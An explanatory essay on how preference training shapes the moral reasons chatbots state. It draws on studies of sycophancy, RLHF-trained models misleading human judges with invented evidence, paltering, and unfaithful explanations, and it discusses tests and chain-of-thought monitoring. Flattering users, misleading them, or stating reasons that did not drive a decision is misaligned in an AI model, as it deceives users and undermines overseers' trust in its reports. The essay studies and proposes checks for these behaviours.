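The nearest evidence about moral reasons comes from four models whose developers released one version after supervised fine-tuning and another after further training on preferences. The second stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. Samway and colleagues gave both versions their dilemmas about self-driving cars and scored the reasons from −1 (all rule-based) to 1 (all outcome-based):

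| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.04 | −0.10 |
| Tülu 3 70B | −0.07 | −0.12 |
| Instella 3B | 0.26 | 0.33 |

The three larger models moved towards rules and the smallest moved towards outcomes. Samway and colleagues suggest that optimising for human preferences may reinforce rule-based considerations in larger models. Four models are too few to establish this, especially since one moved the other way. Preference data can also come from AI judges, so a shift may not reflect what people like.

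The shifts were also much smaller than the 98% example. If every reason was one of the two kinds, OLMo 2 13B went from 48% rule-based to 55%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3. At β = 0.1, a preference of less than 51% would be enough to produce that shift. We can't tell from the comparison whether the preference was that weak or whether training fell well short of the optimum.

Preference training also made the models save the larger group more often, so their reasons may have changed because their decisions did. But that change in decisions would probably lead to more reasons about the number of lives, and the larger models' reasons moved away from outcomes. This suggests that training may have affected the reasons separately from the decisions.

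### What researchers know about flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it shouldn't. Researchers have studied it at each step, from raters' choices to reward scores to the trained model. But nobody seems to have measured whether raters or reward models prefer rule-based or outcome-based reasons when both support the same verdict.

For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic. They then estimated how each feature affected raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though raters also favoured truthfulness. With the other features held constant, a single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by up to about 6 percentage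 points.

At β = 0.1, a 56% preference for a feature would raise its share of answers from 50% to 92%. In practice, the effects of optimisation were mixed. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during the training of Anthropic's Claude 2, but two kinds became less common when Sharma and colleagues used its reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model. They suggest that this is because sycophancy is only one of several features the reward model favours. Any preference for rule-based reasons would similarly be weighed against preferences for accuracy, relevance and other features.

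Another of their experiments shows that adding a reason to an answer can change its reward without changing its verdict. For 266 common misconceptions, they compared answers that persuasively agreed with the user with answers that corrected the mistake. Claude 2's reward model preferred the sycophantic answer to a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually preferred the correction, although the sycophantic answer won 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. The explanations may have scored well because they were useful or because they made the answers longer. The experiment compared a reason with no reason, so it can't show whether the kind of reason matters.

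Shapira and colleagues tested the link between reward and behaviour more directly, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or doubted a right one. On roughly 30% to 40% of these prompts, reward models gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with the user's mistake than to answers that corrected it. As the formula implies, selecting the highest-scoring answer from larger samples made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

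Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of openly available models at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did so to some extent. This further training includes supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training, so raters' preferences may not be the only cause.

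### Flattery in personal and moral advice

Models can flatter more easily on moral questions because these often have no agreed answer. *PARROT* (2025) summarises a study in which Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 10,404 queries. The models affirmed users far more than humans did when giving advice, and they often endorsed incompatible moral claims. A model that sides with whoever is asking has to justify each side, and it can usually do so by appealing to either duties or outcomes.

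*Position* (2026), a paper on AI and well-being, argues that rewarding affirmation teaches models to confuse emotional support with endorsement. Someone who feels terrible about lying to a friend may need sympathy, but a chatbot shouldn't tell them the lie was justified just because they need it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns about preference data that puts too much weight on being supportive or confident, and gives the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic.

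Raters don't always reward agreement, though. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined nearly 64,000 comparisons from three datasets. An AI grader scored how far each answer agreed with the user. The last column covers only moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, and gives the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one:

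| Dataset | Preferred the more agreeable answer | Answers equally agreeable | Preferred the less agreeable answer | Gap for invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

When the answers differed in agreeableness, raters in the first two datasets chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time, close to the 60% in the worked example. But these answers also differed in other ways, and agreeing with a user is often right.

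The results for invalid moral claims vary widely. Chatbot Arena collects votes from its users, who usually judge answers to their own questions. HH-RLHF paid crowdworkers to choose as if they had written the requests, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. People may especially want agreement when their own conduct is in question. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the same person writes the question and rates the answers. If so, a company that collected ratings of moral advice from the people who asked for it might teach its chatbot to give whatever reasons justify those people's conduct.

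### More convincing without being more correct

An argument can win approval for a wrong answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a model to answer questions about long passages by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. People had three minutes to judge each answer. Training raised people's approval of its answers by 6.0 points with one reward model and 9.4 with another, but the model's accuracy barely improved.

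Wen and colleagues also looked only at questions the model got wrong both before and after training. With one reward model, people accepted these wrong answers 41.0% of the time before training and 65.1% after. With the other, acceptance rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Each question had only two options, so a model that was wrong both times gave the same answer both times, and the increase in approval must have come from the text around the answer. The trained model made more consistent arguments and invented more convincing evidence.

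However, the training had serious faults, which Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll describe in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. The chatbot saw only the beginning of each story, which left out information needed to answer about 87% of the questions. The reward model saw the question, the options and the argument, but none of the story. In reruns with the original code, the chatbot learned to give the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

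The three researchers then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer chatbot, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose too. They corrected only one of the original setups and didn't repeat the study with human judges. Still, the original experiment is poor evidence that, when the reward model has the information it needs to judge an answer, ordinary training makes models more misleading.

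For moral explanations, the faulty version may be the better comparison. Its reward model could not check whether an answer was right, so it could reward only arguments that sounded good. Someone rating a moral explanation can check its facts and logic, but can't see whether the stated reason produced the verdict. Training might therefore make moral explanations more plausible without making them more faithful. This is an inference from a different task, and no experiment appears to have measured the plausibility and faithfulness of moral explanations before and after preference training.

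*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports another case in which a model won approval while becoming less honest. After RLHF, more than 80% of the model's answers received the top satisfaction rating. In a marketplace test, it also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifications, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. A chatbot could palter about morality by citing a duty that does apply while leaving out the consideration that decided its advice.

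### Will raters' preferences be consistent enough?

Training can amplify a preference for one kind of reason only if raters have that preference. The health experiments found no reliable difference in how people responded to rule-based and outcome-based messages, so raters may not prefer either kind. But experiments of that size could easily miss a preference as small as 51% to 49%, and people may notice differences between reasons more when they see two answers side by side.

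Raters may also have no settled view of what they like. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports an experiment in which 50 people chose between pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. For four of each person's choices, the next page presented the rejected answer as the one they had picked. They failed to report the switch 91% of the time, and some praised features of the answer they had rejected.

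This shows that people's explanations of their ratings can be unreliable, but it is weaker evidence that the ratings are arbitrary. The page showed only one answer, so people may have had a real preference when they compared the two unfamiliar texts and then forgotten which one they had chosen. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, so many preferences between AI answers are probably weak or vary between people. Training could still amplify one kind of reason if raters preferred it on average.

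Preferences might also cancel out between groups. Suppose half of raters prefer rule-based reasons 60% of the time, and the other half prefer outcome-based reasons 60% of the time. If the reward model treats all raters alike, each kind of reason is preferred 50% of the time overall, and training leaves the mix of reasons unchanged.

But a reward model scores each answer together with the user's message. If people's questions reveal which group they belong to, and raters judge answers to their own questions, the reward model can learn a separate preference for each group. At β = 0.1, the chatbot would then give rule-based reasons to one group and outcome-based reasons to the other, in each case 98% of the time. A company that checked only the average across both groups would find an even mix and might conclude that training had no effect.

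Sycophancy appears to work in a similar way. Shapira and colleagues describe the underlying bias as a preference for whatever view the user has signalled, not for one side of a debate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models, without further training. Whether chatbots appeal to duties or to outcomes depending on what they can infer about a user is still unknown.

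### Training on written principles

A developer could also choose the style of moral reasoning on purpose. In December 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which an AI model judges answers against written principles, replacing some human feedback. A principle might favour explanations that mention people's duties or the likely effects of a decision. If the company published its principles, outsiders could criticise that choice.

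However, the effects of written principles are hard to predict. Chun and Elkins (2024), in *Informed AI Regulation*, tested leading chatbots in 2023 on 14 dilemmas, including whether a scientist should falsify data to fund research that would help hundreds of patients. They expected Claude to reason more from principles because of Constitutional AI, and GPT-4 to pay more attention to circumstances because its training relied on judgements of individual answers. They report that the results were much more surprising. The two models also differed in many other ways, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of written principles.

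Well-meant principles can also encourage flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They trained versions of a small Llama model using grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed these values. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points more common when the values were emphasised. Randomly chosen values sometimes increased such agreement and sometimes reduced it, so the problem seems to depend on which principles a developer picks and how the judge interprets them.

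To correct for sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose that developers subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. The penalty would be just large enough to stop training from making such agreement more common. The same method could in principle keep the mix of moral reasons from changing. In the worked example with a 60% preference, subtracting 0.41 from the score of every rule-based answer would keep the mix even.

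This would require software that reliably recognises each kind of reason, and the model might learn to exploit the software's mistakes. It also would not make explanations more faithful, since a model could cite duties in exactly half of its answers regardless of what had determined those answers.

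## When should stated reasons change a user's trust, and how can they be tested?

Suppose two chatbots recommend honesty about the friend's project. One cites a duty of honesty, and the other predicts that the friend will otherwise waste another year. A month later, the friend has finished the project, can't change it, and asks again what the user thinks. A chatbot that follows a duty of honesty will still recommend telling the truth, but one that considers only results may now recommend praise, because criticism would hurt the friend without helping her.

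Someone who expects to ask for advice again therefore has good reason to care which chatbot she uses, even though both recommended the same thing the first time. A stated reason can also show which facts the advice depends on. If the user knows that her friend is about to drop the project anyway, the warning about a wasted year no longer applies, but the duty to be honest still might.

On the other hand, someone who needs a single answer and can judge it for herself gains little from knowing how the chatbot would handle a different case. Stated reasons help users predict later advice only if they reflect how the chatbot decides. If it cites whichever reason users like best, they would be mistaken to trust it more because it mentioned a duty.

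### Predicting a robot's next judgement

In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022), Krarup, Lindner and colleagues tested whether people can use a stated reason to predict what a robot will decide next. They had built software that checks a robot's plans against an ethical principle. A programmer labels each act as good, bad or neutral in itself and gives each outcome a value. The rule-based principle permits a plan if none of its acts is bad in itself, and the utilitarian principle permits it if no other plan could lead to a better result. A third principle, "do no harm", permits any plan that doesn't cause anything bad.

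In the switch case, each person who survives counts as 1 and each who dies as −1. Pulling the lever saves five people and kills one, so it scores 5 − 1 = 4, while doing nothing scores −5 + 1 = −4. The utilitarian principle therefore permits only pulling the lever. The rule-based principle permits either action, because neither pulling a lever nor standing still is bad in itself.

The software takes its explanation from the same check that decides whether a plan is permissible, so its explanations, unlike a chatbot's, are faithful by design. For example, if two of a plan's three acts are inherently bad, the software can cite both, because removing only one would leave the plan impermissible.

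In the experiment, 245 people read the switch case and a robot's judgement that pulling the lever is permissible. For some, the robot's reason was "because pulling a lever is not inherently bad", and for others it was "because five saved lives is better than one saved life". Everyone then read the footbridge case and rated how likely the robot was to reach each of four judgements about it, such as that pushing the man is ethical.

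The answers that Krarup and colleagues call permissibility ratings were predictions about the robot. The instructions told people to answer "irrespective of your own moral judgment", so the study can't show whether either reason changed participants' own views of pushing or their trust in the robot.

People who read the outcome-based reason thought the robot was much more likely to approve of pushing than people who read the rule-based reason did. The test statistic implies a very large gap, about 1.3 standard deviations. Nobody had told the rule-based group that pushing a man off a bridge is inherently bad, so they apparently worked out from the robot's principle that the robot would object to it.

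Some participants read a longer explanation that also covered the alternative of doing nothing. It did not help them predict the robot's judgement significantly better than the shorter one did, perhaps because people could work out the rest themselves.

The inference was easy in the experiment because participants were told that the robot followed a built-in moral principle and were asked to apply what they had learned. Chatbot users get no such assurance and may never think about the next case. Still, people can evidently treat a stated reason as a clue to later decisions, and doing so was justified for this robot.

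### When talk of rules stops being evidence

Users can learn more about an adviser from its stated reason when other kinds of adviser would rarely give the same one. Suppose 100 advisers keep to rules and 100 maximise good outcomes, and 90 of the rule-keepers and 30 of the outcome-maximisers explain their advice by citing rules. Of the 120 advisers who cite rules, 90 keep to them, so hearing an adviser cite a rule raises the chance that it is a rule-keeper from 50% to 75%.

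Now suppose that training on human approval teaches the outcome-maximisers to cite rules too, without changing how they decide. These are the results, with the rule-keepers still citing rules 90% of the time:

| Outcome-maximisers who cite rules | Chance that an adviser who cites a rule is a rule-keeper |
|---|---|
| 10% | 90% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 50% |

In the last row, citing a rule is no evidence of which kind of adviser the user has. Hearing rules cited in twenty answers wouldn't help either, because both kinds are equally likely to cite one in each answer. A user who didn't know about the training might still put the chance at 75%. Training could easily make both kinds cite rules equally often, since even a modest preference among raters can make one kind of reason dominate a model's answers.

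The advisers' decisions would remain informative. Suppose the friend's project is finished, so honesty can only hurt her, and that 90% of rule-keepers but only 20% of outcome-maximisers still recommend telling the truth. The probability that an adviser who recommends it is a rule-keeper is then 90 / (90 + 20), or about 82%, whatever reasons the adviser gives.

A stated reason can be useful even if it doesn't perfectly reflect how a chatbot reached its decision. A chatbot might add an appeal to duty only after making its decision, and the appeal would still help users predict its behavior if chatbots that do this also tend to follow rules. But users can't count on this link when training can change the reasons a chatbot cites separately from the decisions it makes.

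The example also assumes that each adviser decides in a consistent way, which may not be true of language models. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they can answer from several moral perspectives that are potentially incompatible. If a model decides by rules in one conversation and by outcomes in the next, even a perfectly faithful reason for one answer is a poor predictor of its later advice.

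### Moral deference and its critics

Landes and colleagues summarise the arguments of some philosophers who think that people shouldn't adopt moral views on an adviser's word, even if the adviser is reliable. Alison Hills and others argue that moral deference limits a person's moral growth. Someone who is honest with her friend only because a chatbot recommended it may do the right thing without understanding why it is right, and so be no better prepared for the next difficult conversation. Others object that deferring is inauthentic or unvirtuous, or that people who do it contribute less to their moral community.

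Supporters of artificial moral advisers tend to put more weight on results. If an AI judges moral questions better than its user does, the user will act better by following it, and the friend who gets honest advice benefits whether or not the user understands why. A user can also defer only in part. If she already leans towards honesty, she might treat the chatbot's agreement as one more consideration, as she might a sensible friend's opinion. Some ethicists would avoid the problem by building advisers that ask Socratic questions and leave the conclusion to the user.

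Landes and colleagues think deference to language models is particularly inappropriate because the models don't produce advice out of concern for truth. That alone doesn't seem decisive, since people sensibly rely on thermometers, which have no concern for truth either. However, people can check a thermometer against others, but they have few ways to check how often a chatbot is right about what friends owe each other.

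Landes and colleagues prefer that users weigh the reasons in the advice and ignore who gave them. If friends do owe each other honesty, the user has a reason to be honest, even if that reason didn't produce the chatbot's answer. On this view, an unfaithful explanation can still contain a good argument, though it is poor evidence about the chatbot.

Users can assess some stated reasons better than others. The user can judge for herself whether she owes her friend honesty. "She will waste another year" is a prediction about the friend, and accepting it means trusting the chatbot, which has only the user's description to go on. So a user can avoid moral deference and still depend on the chatbot for the facts. In this example she may be the better judge of the facts too, but a prediction about the effects of a medical treatment would be much harder for her to assess.

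An adviser can also mislead by choosing which good reasons to mention. An answer might give only sound reasons for being honest with a friend, but omit that the friend is recovering from a breakdown and has asked everyone to be gentle. To weigh reasons on their merits, the user needs the important ones on both sides.

People may not weigh the reasons an AI gives. In their own experiment, Landes and colleagues found no significant difference in persuasion between good reasons and no reasons, so telling users to judge the arguments for themselves may not be enough.

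### Comparing reasons in matched pairs

A developer could look for the approval problem before training begins by having raters compare two answers that differ only in the kind of reason. For example:

- "Tell her the truth, because you owe her honesty when she asks for it."
- "Tell her the truth, because she will waste another whole year if you don't."

Both recommend the same thing in 14 words. Matching the length matters because *A moral Turing test* found that response length affected how much people agreed, although an earlier experiment by Garcia and colleagues found no clear effect. The developer would also need pairs that recommend praise, several wordings of each reason, and a random order, so that the result doesn't depend on a single phrase.

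Small preferences take many comparisons to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a preference at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 1.96 / d² independent comparisons, where d is the preference's distance from an even split. Detecting a 60% preference takes about 200 comparisons, a 55% preference about 800, and a 51% preference nearly 20,000. The developer needs more comparisons if the same few raters or dilemmas appear repeatedly.

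Testing a reward model takes much less work, because it scores both answers and can process thousands of pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an average gap of 0.04 between the scores means the higher-scoring answer is predicted to be preferred about 51% of the time. The main uncertainty is then whether the chosen dilemmas and wordings are typical of what users ask.

There seem to be no published audits of this kind for rule-based and outcome-based reasons. Even a clear result might be hard to act on. Raters could prefer duties in cases about promises because the promise is the most important consideration there. Forcing the two scores to be equal would then remove good judgement along with any bias. A developer might learn more by checking whether the preference persists when ethicists of different schools agree that the less popular reason is stronger.

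### Testing reasons on new cases

Matched pairs can show which reasons people approve of, but testing whether a model acts on the reasons it gives requires examining its decisions on new cases. Researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities propose such tests in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas and colleagues, 2026). They distinguish moral performance, or giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, or giving those answers based on morally relevant considerations. They think competence matters for predicting a model's later behavior and for deciding how much the public should trust it.

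Haas and colleagues call the first difficulty the facsimile problem. A model may give a good answer by reasoning about the case or by reproducing patterns from its training data, which includes the famous dilemmas and much commentary on them. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, explains in UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham news site, that the proposed solution is to write cases that models can't have seen, designed so that guessing the expected answer won't work. One of the paper's examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

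The roadmap also calls for changing many features of each case, some morally relevant and some not. UAB Reporter gives the example of lying to a spouse, which is usually wrong but acceptable if it protects a surprise party. A competent model's verdict should depend on whether the lie protects a party, but not on whether it happens on a Monday or a Tuesday.

Models often respond to irrelevant details, such as what day it is. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' answers to moral questions. Haas and colleagues cite research in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended.

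A test of stated reasons needs a baseline for how often a model's recommendation changes when nothing relevant has changed. Suppose a model recommends being honest with a friend and cites a duty, and researchers then change the case so that honesty would do the friend no good. If the duty decided the answer, the model should still recommend honesty. In this invented example, it changes its recommendation in 25% of runs, which might suggest that outcomes influenced its original answer. But if relabelling the options changes the recommendation in 20% of runs, most of that 25% could be noise.

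Researchers may also disagree about the right answer, and if a second model is the judge, its competence would need testing too. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) describes a way around this, which is to test whether a model identifies the same moral features in a case after changes that shouldn't matter morally. The cases cover different kinds of moral concern and range from close relationships to distant ones. Unstable answers would be a bad sign whichever moral theory is correct, but stable answers are less informative because a model could mention a duty every time and never act on it.

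Other proposals assess the quality of the reasoning. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) warns that existing evaluations may not adequately assess moral reasoning. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) scores models on five skills, including identifying the relevant features of a case, assigning moral reasons to them and recognising when information is missing. That last skill is especially important for outcome-based advice. A chatbot that predicts a wasted year without asking how close the friend is to finishing has missed relevant information, even if honesty turns out to be right.

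*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a proposal by Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert to test whether a model's justification holds up under scrutiny. This would expose weak arguments but not ones that misrepresent how the model reached its advice, so it would do little to help a user predict a chatbot's later advice.

Users can roughly check a chatbot's stated reasons by starting a new conversation and changing the fact it cited. If it recommended honesty and warned about a wasted year, the user can say the project is already finished and see whether the recommendation changes. One try proves little because models are sensitive to wording. But if the chatbot still recommends honesty across several versions, it probably wasn't relying mainly on the wasted year.

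### Showing reasons of each kind

A chatbot could also give users the strongest rule-based reason and the strongest outcome-based reason in every answer. It would then have less opportunity to persuade people by choosing the more popular kind of reason.

Models may need help to do this well. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared human and AI judgements of detailed real-life dilemmas. Models agreed with people when most people agreed, but on divisive dilemmas they relied on a narrower set of values than people did. Prompting models to consider a wider range of values substantially reduced this difference. The finding is about what models write, so it doesn't show whether users would make better decisions after reading the wider range.

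Giving two reasons for the same recommendation could even make it harder for users to judge the advice themselves. For example, "You owe her honesty, and she will waste another year otherwise" makes honesty look right both as a duty and for its consequences. Users who want to make up their own minds also need the best reasons against honesty, such as the friend's fragile confidence or a promise to support her whatever happens. The chatbot can still say which side it finds stronger.

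Balanced answers also have drawbacks. They are longer, and people who skim may read only the recommendation or remember only the reasons they already liked. If the two sides aren't equally strong, giving them equal space can mislead. If every answer contains both kinds of reason, users can no longer learn from the reasons how the chatbot decides. That loss is small if training has already made the reasons uninformative, but significant if they accurately reflected how the chatbot decides.

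### Training models to give their real reasons

The most direct remedy would be to train models to explain their decisions faithfully. A developer might do this by adapting Krarup and colleagues' prediction task. The model gives a verdict and a reason, and a reader who sees only these predicts the model's verdicts on several new cases. The developer then rewards the model when the predictions are right.

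A model could earn this reward by describing its decisions more accurately or by changing its decisions to fit its descriptions. Both would make its reasons more useful to someone deciding whether to trust it. The second might also make its advice worse, because simple rules are easy to predict and the model could start applying one where it doesn't belong. The developer would also have to check the quality of the verdicts. The training would cover only the kinds of case the developer thought to include, and ratings based on approval could lead the model to go back to giving reasons that people like.

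None of the tests of moral competence above involved training a model this way, so there is no direct evidence that it would work for moral advice. For now, developers can at least preserve the evidence they have by keeping models' chains of thought readable. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue for this in an essay for the DeepMind Institute, so that people can monitor the chains of thought for deception. A readable chain of thought can still omit what decided the answer, but it gives researchers more to compare with the model's behaviour than a short final explanation does.

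### What developers want from moral advice

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human intentions and values so they can use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation.

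Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the core values of OpenAI's new Model Spec as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under honesty and transparency, models should be truthful about what they know, what they do and what they are uncertain about. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An earlier version, described in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, warned against "steering users with an agenda".

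Applying these principles to moral advice takes some interpretation, but their implications are fairly clear. A chatbot isn't being truthful about what it does if it cites a duty because duties persuade people, when something else decided its answer. The emphasis on people's ability to understand and choose resembles the philosophers' case against moral deference. That emphasis favours explaining the considerations on each side over finding the reason most likely to make the user agree.

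The Spec mixes rules with attention to outcomes. Under harm minimisation, for example, models should respect firm safety boundaries and consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions. A model trained on the Spec could therefore sincerely cite either kind of reason.

In the January 2026 text of *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic says it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules, because judgement can adapt to new situations. It accepts that relying on judgement makes a model less predictable and harder to evaluate. It thinks clear rules make more sense when mistakes would be very harmful, when a model's judgement may not be robust, or when the lack of firm commitments would give people an incentive to manipulate the model.

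If Claude cites a duty of honesty, it may have weighed that duty against other considerations in this particular case. Its future behavior can therefore be hard to predict even if it is sincere about the duty, and a user shouldn't assume that it will apply the duty as a fixed rule next time.

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always reflect the constitution's ideals and promises to be open about the differences, for example in its system cards. OpenAI says that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring new ways to train them on its principles, as reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

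In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany criticizes Anthropic for providing little context on how it uses the constitution in training, and for avoiding hard questions such as what happens if Claude's expected loyalty to the company conflicts with its commitment to building trust in information. The missing context on training matters more to a user trying to judge Claude's moral advice, because a published principle is weak evidence about a model unless the user knows how strongly training reinforced it.

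Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new Spec similar in substance to the old one and criticises many of its new examples for having overdetermined answers, meaning that several considerations support the same answer. Such examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A test in which duty and outcomes both favour honesty has the same weakness, because a model can answer correctly whichever consideration it follows.
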